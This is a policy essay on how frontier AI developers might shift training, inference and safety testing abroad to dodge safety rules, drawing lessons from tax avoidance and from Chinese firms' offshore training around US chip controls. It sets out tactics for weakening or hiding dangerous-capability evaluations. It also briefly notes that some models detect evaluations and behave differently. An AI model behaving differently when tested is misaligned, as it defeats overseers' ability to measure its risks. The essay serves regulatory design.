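# Preventing Offshore Avoidance of Frontier AI Safety Rules: Lessons from Tax Law

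## What regulatory arbitrage is, and what an AI developer can move

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that weaker rules apply to it while its economic substance stays much the same. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) describes how shipowners avoid costly safety and labour rules by registering large ships in Panama or Liberia and running them from elsewhere. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do something similar. If one country requires safety tests before a model's release, or reports on large training runs, a developer might do the work in a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country or state whose AI safety rules are absent, weaker or unenforced.

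Many people predict that AI developers will engage in regulatory arbitrage. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* likens them to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to escape a king's tax. OpenAI has warned that arbitrage will drive AI development towards places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which treats the warning as part of the industry's case against regulation. These are forecasts, and OpenAI would itself be subject to the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examined ways a firm might avoid the European Union's AI Act and found little documentation of anyone doing so yet. In tax, people have observed this behaviour and measured its results for decades.

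### Arbitrage, avoidance, evasion and plain relocation

Parties engage in regulatory arbitrage when they exploit a gap "between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment", according to a widely used definition in Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though Delaware's corporate law would suit it best. Incorporating in Bermuda changes how the law treats the company but not the business it does.

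Financial arbitrage tends to close the price gap it exploits, because traders push the lower price up by buying and the higher price down by selling. But a gap that law creates can persist for as long as the rules differ. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) is about this persistence.

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term "regulatory arbitrage" to deregulation-era talk of offshore finance. Murray complains that some writers now use it for every kind of legal avoidance, which encourages the fatalist view that all regulation is futile. A narrower sense is more useful here. Pollman separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries or states, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal labels for similar things. Offshore AI is mainly jurisdictional arbitrage, though a developer can combine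 the two, for example by training abroad and then calling the result a research project.

A developer that builds a data centre abroad for cheap electricity, or opens an office there to win new customers, is relocating for ordinary business reasons. The test is whether it would still have gone if both countries had identical safety rules. If so, the move is not arbitrage, even if the developer benefits from the weaker rules. In practice, motives can be mixed, and a company that moves for the weaker rules will also offer a commercial reason, such as cheap electricity.

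Avoidance keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, whereas evasion breaks the rule, usually by concealment. Suppose a country requires a report on every large training run inside its borders. A developer avoids the rule if it openly trains in another country, and evades it if it trains at home and either files nothing or falsifies its records to make the run look small. The United Nations' *Definition of Terms and Phrases* (2023) makes the same distinction for tax, and adds that avoidance generally involves some artificiality in the legal form.

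There is no sharp line between tax fraud and successful tax planning. The United Nations' *Note on the Revision of the Manual* (2011), a draft chapter for treaty negotiators, describes a continuum from criminal fraud through civil fraud and avoidance that is blocked by an anti-avoidance rule to planning that succeeds. Blocked avoidance matters most for AI policy because the company has committed no fraud, yet the arrangement fails and the company owes the tax it would have owed without it. Often nobody knows which side of the line a scheme is on until somebody challenges it in court, as the Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion*, a campaign group's explainer, points out.

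Lawyers call this uncertain territory "avoision". Pollman credits Leo Katz with coining the word in 1996, but the Institute of Economic Affairs had already used it in the title of *Tax avoision* in 1979. Yew and colleagues apply it to AI with a three-part test: the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm.

### Training, inference and evaluation

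To train a model, a developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through a network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A further stage, post-training, refines the network for particular tasks, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that gains in ability increasingly come from this stage. All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which developers often rent from a data centre. Few countries have enough compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a division between a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Large training runs are also rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated in mid-2025 that they happened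 once or twice a year and that only a few companies were capable of them. A country that hopes to attract frontier training needs a large number of chips and the electricity to run them. The trained model, however, is a file of weights that the developer can move anywhere.

Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. The model can run on different hardware from what it was trained on, and a data centre in one country can answer a customer in another within seconds. Some inference happens outside data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes tools that run compressed versions of openly released models on consumer machines, where a cloud provider cannot monitor them. A developer may also use a model inside its own organisation, with no outside customer, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that rules which apply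 when a product reaches the market may miss this use, partly because a public release produces signals that regulators can observe and internal use does not.

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. It is the easiest of the three activities to move, since testers need access to the model and some compute but no giant cluster. But a developer that tests in a country with no reporting duty may learn that its model is dangerous without having to tell any government. Distance also makes the results harder to check. They already need checking because, as the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

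### Connecting factors and the A-B-C company

Whether a law applies to an activity has to depend on some fact about the activity, such as where the servers, the parent company or the customers are. Lawyers call that fact the connecting factor. Regulatory arbitrage consists largely of finding out which fact a law uses and then changing it, preferably without changing anything else.

Sometimes this takes little effort. Pollman recounts that before Europe's new data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that its American headquarters, under less strict privacy law, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users whom its Irish office had previously managed. Other attempts fail, as when Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law and argued that the law did not reach conduct on remote servers. Yew and colleagues describe how the court refused to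 dismiss the case. It treated the people rather than the servers as the connecting factor, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

The A-B-C company is an invented example for testing each remedy. Its parent is headquartered in country A, which has strict safety rules. Its subsidiary is in country B, which has permissive rules, and owns a data centre there. The parent's engineers in A write the training code and send it to the subsidiary, which trains and tests the model in B, holds the weights there and sells access over the internet to customers in country C, where the rules are also strict.

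If country A regulates only training on its own soil, it misses the company, but if it regulates whatever its resident parent companies control, it catches the whole arrangement. Country C can act when the model reaches its customers, which never happens if the subsidiary keeps the model for the group's own research. In 2023, Nussbaum imagined a more elaborate version, with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland, a data centre in Brazil and a shell company in Guernsey.

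### When moving pays

Would the A-B-C company bother? Fleischer's answer, which Pollman quotes, is that such planning is rational so long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. The United Nations' note applies the same logic to a company that routes an investment through a third country to use its tax treaty: the tax saved has to justify the cost of the extra entity. Add the risk of getting caught and the rule becomes:

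S > R + M + pF

S is the compliance cost and delay the company saves. R is the cost of moving, and M is the revenue the company loses by moving. The chance of being caught is p, and F is the penalty.

The numbers in this example are invented. Escaping A's rules saves the company $20 million in tests and paperwork and lets it release its model two months earlier, which is worth another $100 million, so S is $120 million. Moving costs $45 million, and the company loses $25 million of revenue from customers who distrust a model from B. It also faces a one in ten chance of a $300 million penalty, so pF is $30 million. The right-hand side comes to $100 million, which is less than S, so the company moves, for an expected gain of $20 million.

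With everything else fixed, the company stays put once p rises above about 17 per cent, which is (120 − 45 − 25) ÷ 300. If it already owns the data centre in B, R might be only $5 million, and then p has to exceed 30 per cent before staying is cheaper. Even if A's enforcement doesn't change, C can reduce the incentive to move by demanding the same tests of anyone who sells there. The company then has to do the tests and wait for the results wherever it is based, so S shrinks to what it saves by avoiding A's additional requirements. That might be $20 million, which is less than the cost of moving.

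Avoiding delay is the main reason to move in this example, which is probably realistic. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, compared with maximum penalties of €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. No frontier developer would relocate a training run to save €400,000, although these estimates are not specific to frontier models, whose compliance costs may be much higher.

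The rule simplifies by treating the company as indifferent between a certain cost and a gamble with the same average cost, and F counts only if somebody can collect it. Some costs that belong in R and M also can't be estimated confidently in advance. Pollman stresses that laws come in bundles, so a developer that chooses B for its lax AI rules also gets B's courts, workforce and politics. Public anger can also hurt a company. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, citing among other things a software tool that Uber companies had used to evade enforcement elsewhere.

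### What tax has to offer

A company's residence state is the country where it is resident for tax purposes, and that country may generally tax its worldwide income. The source state is the country where income arises. A tax haven, the tax counterpart of a permissive jurisdiction, imposes little or no tax on the profits that companies book there. For the A-B-C company, A is the parent's residence state and B would be the haven. C's ability to tax the company is limited because tax treaties usually let a country tax a foreign business only if it has a permanent establishment there, and having customers in the country is not enough to create one without a fixed place of business or a dependent agent.

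Profit shifting is the tax-motivated transfer of profits within a multinational group from high-tax to low-tax countries. The group can misprice trade between its subsidiaries, lend money from a tax haven to a high-tax country and collect interest, or assign a patent or an algorithm to the haven and collect royalties there without moving the engineers. The arm's length principle in tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but a unique algorithm may have no such price. Model weights are the same sort of asset, which is one reason the comparison with tax holds better for weights than for the chips that produce them.

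*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside the parent's home country in 2015. The estimate is based on comparing profits with wages. In Ireland, foreign firms booked about $8 of pre-tax profit for every $1 they paid Irish staff, while local firms booked about 50 cents. The paper treats most of that excess as shifted profit, after checking how much of it real differences between the firms could explain. Capital intensity explained no more than a tenth.

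*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, the latest update, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, finds that companies shifted $1,038 billion in profits in 2023, or 34 per cent of foreign profits, up from 4 per cent in 1975. The figures before 2015 depend on the assumption that American companies always did about half of the shifting.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argued that an earlier version of the estimate confused ordinary tax competition among developed nations with evasion through rogue ones. The objection is partly fair to the label "haven", since the list includes Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland. It is weaker against the measurement, which tries to exclude profits that real activity explains. Applying the label to such countries is still instructive for AI, because so few countries have the chips for frontier training that a permissive jurisdiction is more likely to resemble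 the Netherlands than the Cayman Islands.

Tax is a useful comparison because governments have tried to stop profit shifting and economists have measured what happened next. In 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a joint project against it. In 2017 an American law cut the federal tax rate on company profits from 35 to 21 per cent and added rules against shifting. Gidron and colleagues find that the shifted share of foreign profits rose by 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015 and fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards, though they caution that this does not establish cause. The whole decline after 2018 came from American multinationals, whose shifted share fell from over 50 per cent to 41 per cent by 2023. For companies with headquarters elsewhere, it rose from 27 to 31 per cent.

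That pattern suggests that the international project did not work by itself. It also leaves unclear how much the tighter American rules helped, because the same law lowered the US tax rate, which reduces the reward for leaving. Country A could similarly bring its developers home by dropping the safety tests they had left to escape.

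## How training, inference and evaluation can be moved abroad

A multinational can shift profits by changing a price in a contract between two of its subsidiaries. Moving a training run is harder, because somebody has to install and power thousands of advanced chips in the other country. However, the developer does not have to own those chips or send many people there. Chinese AI companies have trained models abroad in this way since at least 2025. Their experience is good evidence that training can move, but because they were working around an American export control rather than a safety rule, it is much weaker evidence that safety rules would cause developers to move it.

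### Training on rented chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until Washington also restricted remote access in November 2026, the ban limited where sellers could ship the chips but not necessarily who could use them through an overseas cloud, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not buy a server of these chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, could still rent one in Malaysia.

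Huang and Lin (2025) report in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers loaded the data onto them, planning to build a model there and bring it home. Malaysia's government began checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

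Larger developers lease whole data centres. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models across Southeast Asia. Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made specially for China. The Chinese developer typically leases a data centre that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. This complied with American law because the administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule meant to close the loophole.

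Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance arranged to use a Malaysian cluster of 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, or nearly $70,000 a chip. A local company, Aolani Cloud, would own and operate it. A developer needs chips wherever it trains, so R, the relocation cost in the rule for when moving pays, includes only the extra costs of moving: the cluster owner's margin, travel, data transfer, and any problems caused by having the engineers in another country. These extra costs are probably a small fraction of the $2.5 billion. The cluster's owner also carries much of the risk of owning hardware in a place the developer may later want to leave.

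Some work stayed in China anyway. Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so customising a model on a Chinese client's own records has to happen there. DeepSeek, another leading developer, trained domestically on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the bans, and worked with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Data rules can therefore keep work in a country even while chip restrictions push it out, and a developer with enough chips at home has less reason to go abroad.

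American law also treated buying chips and renting them differently. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, confirmed that anyone selling advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence. The requirement dated from 2023, but the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the repeal of the Biden-era rule had left its scope unclear. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's best processors without licences. Selling the chips to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia therefore required a licence, even though ByteDance itself could rent the same chips from another company there.

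The A-B-C company could make the same move to escape a safety rule. It would move only the computation, the training data and perhaps a few technicians to B, while its engineers, parent, customers and chip supplier stayed where they are. This would avoid a licence requirement for large training runs in A, or a duty on A's data centres to report them, but not a rule that applies to the parent or to sales in C.

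The EU's AI Act may already have a gap of this kind. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether that copyright law covers machine learning outside the EU. A firm could exploit this uncertainty by moving its training abroad while still selling the model in Europe. They offer this as a possibility and name no firm that has done it.

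### Moonshot and Megaspeed

In two cases from 2026, companies are accused of something worse than renting. Both cases concern export controls, and neither company is accused of going abroad to escape a safety test.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, then alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, though Stan (2026), in *White House*, notes that Nvidia's boss disagreed. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, writes that Chinese officials and state-backed media treated the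 accusations as part of an American campaign to contain China.

Kratsios made two different claims about chips in that sentence. If Moonshot acquired the servers without a licence, it broke American export rules. If it only used somebody else's servers in Thailand, it was probably doing what Alibaba and ByteDance did. Remote access was not illegal at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The word "likely" also shows that Kratsios was inferring what the chips were for.

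Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a technique called distillation. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that those outputs had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates made that possible. This dispute is about access to a rival's model and would be the same if Moonshot had done all its training in Beijing.

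A few days after the accusation, the bureau's enforcement staff began compiling two lists, one of countries where black markets move restricted chips into China and one of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. Stanciuc describes the second list as unusual because the conduct it covered was lawful. It was unclear whether the bureau could police cloud contracts, since its powers had developed around the movement of physical goods. A safety regulator could have the same problem if its statute is written in terms of facilities and a company only rents computing power.

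Megaspeed International is a harder case because it may have both rented out chips lawfully and smuggled them. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Singapore cloud company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. That business was lawful in principle. But The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that American investigators suspect the company also bought Nvidia processors, supposedly for those data centres, and routed them to customers in China.

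*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025. On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, along with its parent, Swiftdata, and four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. It also listed a Singapore company, owned by Alibaba, that had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries. American companies now need a licence to supply any of them, and will probably not get one.

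A blacklisting is an administrative decision, not a conviction. American officials say Megaspeed may have broken export controls, while Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there. Malaysia is also investigating.

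Reporters who visited the company's Singapore office saw nobody behind its locked glass doors. They found that the registered address of its Thai company was a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space, and that an interior design firm occupied Swiftdata's registered address. This suggests that a corporate group can import billions of dollars of chips while keeping hardly anyone at its official addresses, so regulators can't find out who is using the chips by visiting those addresses. It doesn't prove smuggling, since a business that rents out distant servers doesn't need a busy head office.

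The Megaspeed case is relevant to safety rules because the lawful and unlawful versions of such a business look similar from outside. In both, a Southeast Asian company buys a great many chips and has Chinese customers. The difference is where the chips end up. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the American government blacklisted it. Country A would have similar trouble telling whether the subsidiary in B was training a model for its parent or for an unrelated client.

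### Serving customers from abroad

To move inference, a developer copies the weights to servers in another country and keeps serving the same customers, who may not notice. The Irish Times reports that developers already use data centres in Southeast Asia both to train models and to serve overseas customers. The customers and the revenue they bring stay where they were, so moving inference avoids a law only if that law applies based on where the servers are.

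The concern that companies could avoid rules by moving servers abroad dates from the early days of the commercial internet. Yew and colleagues quote testimony on Europe's 1998 privacy directive by Robert Litan, who doubted that any agency could discipline website operators who moved their servers offshore. They also mention lawyers in Italy and South Korea who had little leverage over American-hosted sites that carried material about their citizens. Yew and colleagues suggest that companies deploying AI in the EU might likewise run their computations elsewhere. Moving servers alone seems unlikely to achieve much, because the EU AI Act covers deployers established in the EU, including a company with offices in Paris that rents a server in Singapore.

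A user can also leave the model where it is and buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies have confirmed that they sell access to advanced AI to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

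Nothing physical has to move. The parent stays in China, the model stays on the American company's servers, and the only legally relevant thing in Singapore is the name on the contract. The arrangement also costs very little for a group that already has a Singapore subsidiary. Under the chip guidance of May 2026, the seller had to ask where the buyer's parent had its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counted as Chinese when it wanted to buy an advanced chip, but as a Singapore customer it could buy answers from a model running on such a chip.

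This structure could defeat a safety rule too. Suppose A bars developers from offering a model with strong hacking abilities to customers in A who haven't passed a background check. A company in A that would fail the check asks its affiliate in B to buy access, and the company's staff in A then use the affiliate's account. This is avoidance if the rule applies to whoever signs the contract, because the company has kept to the letter of it, but evasion if the rule applies to whoever uses the model. In the second case, hiding the real users from the developer makes the violation worse.

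### A person or a program in between

Yew and colleagues suggest two more elaborate, hypothetical structures for avoiding a provision of the EU's AI Act that covers foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. In both, the company would try to argue that what arrives in the EU is not AI output.

In the first, the company runs its models outside the EU and sends the outputs to staff who are also outside the EU. The staff consult the outputs, make a decision, and send only the decision into the EU. The A-B-C company might do this for a bank in C that is deciding which loan applicants to accept. The model in B scores the applicants, a clerk in B reads the scores and draws up a list, and the bank receives the list. If C regulates only AI output that people use in C, the company can say that the bank used a clerk's judgment rather than AI output.

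Yew and colleagues note that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and repeat its mistakes, so the clerk may add very little judgment. If so, the applicants face much the same risk as if the model had decided directly, but without the protection C's law would have given them in that case.

The second structure replaces the clerk with ordinary software. In their example, several models outside the EU label the speech, images and sounds in a video. A simple program with fixed rules, also outside the EU, combines those labels into a single tag, and the company sends only the tag to a search engine that Europeans use. The company can then claim that Europeans are using the output of a conventional program. Running the program continuously would cost almost nothing, so this version would be much cheaper than hiring clerks.

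Similar arguments have been made before. In the United States, scholars have argued that a company can sometimes avoid medical device regulation by having a medical professional review its software's output. Workday, which makes recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would cover only AI that is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Yew and colleagues think this could let Workday argue that the policies don't cover merely collating signals from AI.

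The drafters of the EU's AI Act anticipated some of this. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, states that the Act should reach foreign companies whose output is intended for use in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues argue that a company that puts a human between the AI and its European users can still dispute whether what Europeans use came from an AI.

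These structures look much more useful for narrow decisions than for what frontier developers mostly sell. A bank can wait a day for a list of applicants, but a programmer who asks a model for code wants the model's own code within seconds, and having a clerk in B retype or approve each answer would ruin the product. Software could replace the clerk and be fast enough, but if it passes the model's text along unchanged, it is hard to see what argument for avoiding the rules would remain. So M, the revenue lost by restructuring, would be very high for a general-purpose chatbot and might be close to zero for a credit score. The risk of avoidance is greater where a frontier model is built invisibly into another company's hiring or lending service.

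### Downloadable weights

In all of these arrangements, the developer controls where the model runs. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't, because anyone can download the weights. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that many run it on American chips. Feldgoise and colleagues object that American infrastructure is helping China's AI industry, but hosting by foreign companies also limits any safety rule that depends on the developer's location.

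Suppose the A-B-C company publishes its weights from B. Country C can still regulate cloud companies on its territory that host the model, and businesses that build products with it. But C can't make the developer withdraw or repair the model, because other people now hold copies. If C bans hosting, its residents can use a host in B or, if the model is small enough, run it at home.

For now, size limits who can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Running the full model therefore requires a large server, which its owner usually rents out. A rule about data centres could cover most uses of a model that large, but it would miss smaller and compressed models, which keep improving.

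Open weights also make the timing of a rule important. If Moonshot did train K3 on chips in Thailand, and doing so was unlawful, punishing the company now would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Safety rules have the same limit, so a country that wants to keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading has to act before its release. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the country has some chance of getting it switched off later.

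Many rules barely address inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds in force are based on the compute used in training, although a developer can also get better results by letting a trained model work longer on each question or by sampling many answers. In its example, an ability might need 10^26 arithmetic operations of training in one design but only 10^24, a hundredth as much, in a design that does more work at inference. A company could then openly train below the threshold at home and run the compute-heavy inference wherever it liked.

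Ansari also examined twenty ways of governing inference, including monitoring and enforcement, and found that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The difference depends mostly on who is cooperating. A commercial provider in C that wants to keep its licence will monitor its customers, but a host in B that C can't reach may not. Users who retrain an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though controls outside the model, such as a cloud provider's, may survive.

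### Testing abroad

What follows is hypothetical, and it considers what the A-B-C company could do if A required tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release.

The company could start by looking for a lenient tester. If A requires an independent test but accepts a certificate from any qualified organisation, the company can choose a firm in B that sets easy questions, gives itself little time or depends on the company for most of its income. Little besides the contract has to move, because the tester can use the model over the internet while the weights stay where they are. The company may even save money if the lenient firm charges less. This tactic works against a rule that requires a test without controlling who performs it or how, but it would fail if A's regulator picked the tester or repeated the test itself.

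A lenient tester may miss problems that the company itself needs to know about. If its model helps a customer commit a crime, the company could face lawsuits and public anger. It might therefore run a rigorous test privately and a lenient one for the certificate. The company would then have information that A's regulator lacked, which is arguably worse than if nobody had looked.

A second reason to move evaluations abroad is that countries differ in which hazardous research they allow and in the permits and supervision they require. To learn whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, researchers might want volunteers to attempt related laboratory work with its help. They might also want the model to attack a realistic network to see whether it can break into computers. Moving laboratory work abroad costs much more than hiring a different tester, because the company has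 to move people and materials as well as model access, and an accident would harm people in B.

Moving a test abroad is not always bad for safety. Strict laws in A may forbid an experiment that would reveal a real danger, and it may only be possible to run that experiment somewhere else. Blocking every offshore test would then prevent people from learning about such dangers. But a company that goes abroad to run a cheaper, sloppier test would also claim that it went to run a better one. A can reasonably ask companies to report the results back, with enough detail to judge how the testers worked.

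A third possibility is to keep the results in B. Suppose A requires its developers to report any dangerous ability that they discover. The subsidiary in B conducts the tests and stores the findings, and the parent in A truthfully says that it has discovered nothing. This works only if A's law doesn't treat the subsidiary's knowledge as the parent's. In that case, the developer would seem to need little more than a separate filing system to avoid reporting.

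In practice the arrangement would probably be awkward. The engineers who could fix the model are in A, and they have to be told about a problem before they can fix it. Once they are told, the knowledge is in A and the duty to report applies. The company can avoid this by moving the engineers or the decision to release the model to B, but that means moving a substantial part of the business. It can also keep the engineers ignorant and sell a model with a known flaw, but then it loses most of the benefit of testing and would look terrible in court.

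Calling such tests research might help a company hide their purpose. The EU's Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues note that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They worry that firms could move work into research units knowing that some of it will probably end up in products. They compare this to Japan's use of a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. An offshore laboratory that tested unreleased models could claim to be doing science. The claim would sometimes be true, but it would be hard to believe if a model the laboratory had tested went on sale the following month.

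### Do safety rules drive developers abroad?

The option of moving abroad matters little if developers don't want to leave, but companies have threatened to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites in a footnote a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation became too burdensome, which Reuters attributed to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It's unclear what leaving would have involved. An American company that stops selling in Europe gives up customers, which is nearly the opposite of regulatory arbitrage, where a company tries to keep its customers while avoiding the rules.

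*Mutually Assured Deregulation* questions such warnings. It argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that companies report faster development under well-designed governance. Its evidence includes a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

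This is a good reply to the claim that any regulation will drive a country's AI industry abroad, but it is less convincing as evidence about relocation. Rich countries with many customers tend to attract investment and also tend to regulate, so money could flow to them in spite of their rules. A factory is also much harder to move than a contract for testing or inference. If environmental rules rarely drive out steelworks, the reason may be that steelworks are expensive to rebuild, which would tell us little about activities that a company can move quickly.

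Estimates of compliance costs don't show whether developers would move abroad either. Yew and colleagues cite a forecast that the EU's AI Act will add as much as 17 per cent to the development costs of the projects it affects, along with the figure of up to €400,000 mentioned earlier. If both describe the same kind of project, that project costs about €2.4 million. A frontier training run costs far more, and the percentage may not stay the same at that scale. If it did, a developer spending €1 billion would face €170 million in compliance costs and might well look at other countries, whereas a cost that stayed near €400,000 would be negligible.

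Developers did respond to the chip controls. Offshore training by Chinese companies rose after the April 2025 restriction, and the people involved said they went abroad for the chips. But if they had stayed, they would have had to train on worse hardware, or perhaps not train a competitive model at all. A developer facing a safety rule can usually stay and run the tests. Its incentive to leave starts to resemble ByteDance's only if the rule forbids the training run or delays the release long enough for a competitor to release first.

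Developers also have other reasons to build abroad. Some want to be near foreign customers. Others may face growing opposition at home. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that American technology companies may look to Latin America for a more accommodating environment as voters of both parties turn against data centres. In Utah, protesters went to the State Capitol to oppose a proposed site of about 40,000 acres. A company that leaves because of such opposition may be engaging in regulatory arbitrage, but it would be escaping rules on land, water or electricity, and it might accept any safety test its new host imposed.

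Politics can also keep data centres at home. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump was looking to ban American companies from building AI data centres in foreign countries. Under such a ban, an American developer might keep its data centres at home however strict the safety rules became, and anyone who looked only at where data centres were built would conclude that the rules had driven nobody away.

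Counting data centres is therefore a poor way to find out whether safety rules cause relocation. A better study would choose one rule with a clear threshold and compare developers just above it with those just below, before and after the rule took effect. It would track contracts, testing and releases as well as data centres. Without such a study, a threat to leave is more credible when it concerns an evaluation contract or an affiliate's account than when it concerns a $2.5 billion cluster, because the first two cost little to move.

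## What current AI safety laws attach to

Whether any of these moves would work depends on what the law attaches to. The four main frontier AI laws, those of the European Union, California, New York and South Korea, attach to the supply of a model or to the company that trained it. None requires a licence for a training run or depends mainly on where the chips are. Renting a cluster in B is therefore a poor way to escape them if the company still sells to the same customers. The laws constrain a model much less if the company keeps it for its own use.

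### The European Union

Article 2 of the EU AI Act binds anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also binds deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems, if they are in the EU. Foreign providers and deployers are also covered if the output of their systems is used in the EU.

A model becomes a system when somebody adds other components to it, such as a user interface. The Act's frontier safety duties fall on model providers, and which duties apply depends on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.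 Its provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act comes closest to regulating training through a duty to give notice. A provider that knows a model will pass 10^25 training operations has two weeks to tell the Commission, which expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. This duty applies wherever the chips are located. However, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A developer in B that has not decided whether to sell in Europe can therefore argue that it isn't a provider yet and doesn't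 have to give notice. That argument gets weaker as the launch approaches, and fails when the company starts selling in the EU.

Splitting the work between companies does little to avoid the rules either. Under the guidelines, a company that has somebody else develop a model and then markets it is the provider. If the A-B-C company's subsidiary trains a model, the provider's duties therefore fall on whichever company sells it, parent or subsidiary. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it sells there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

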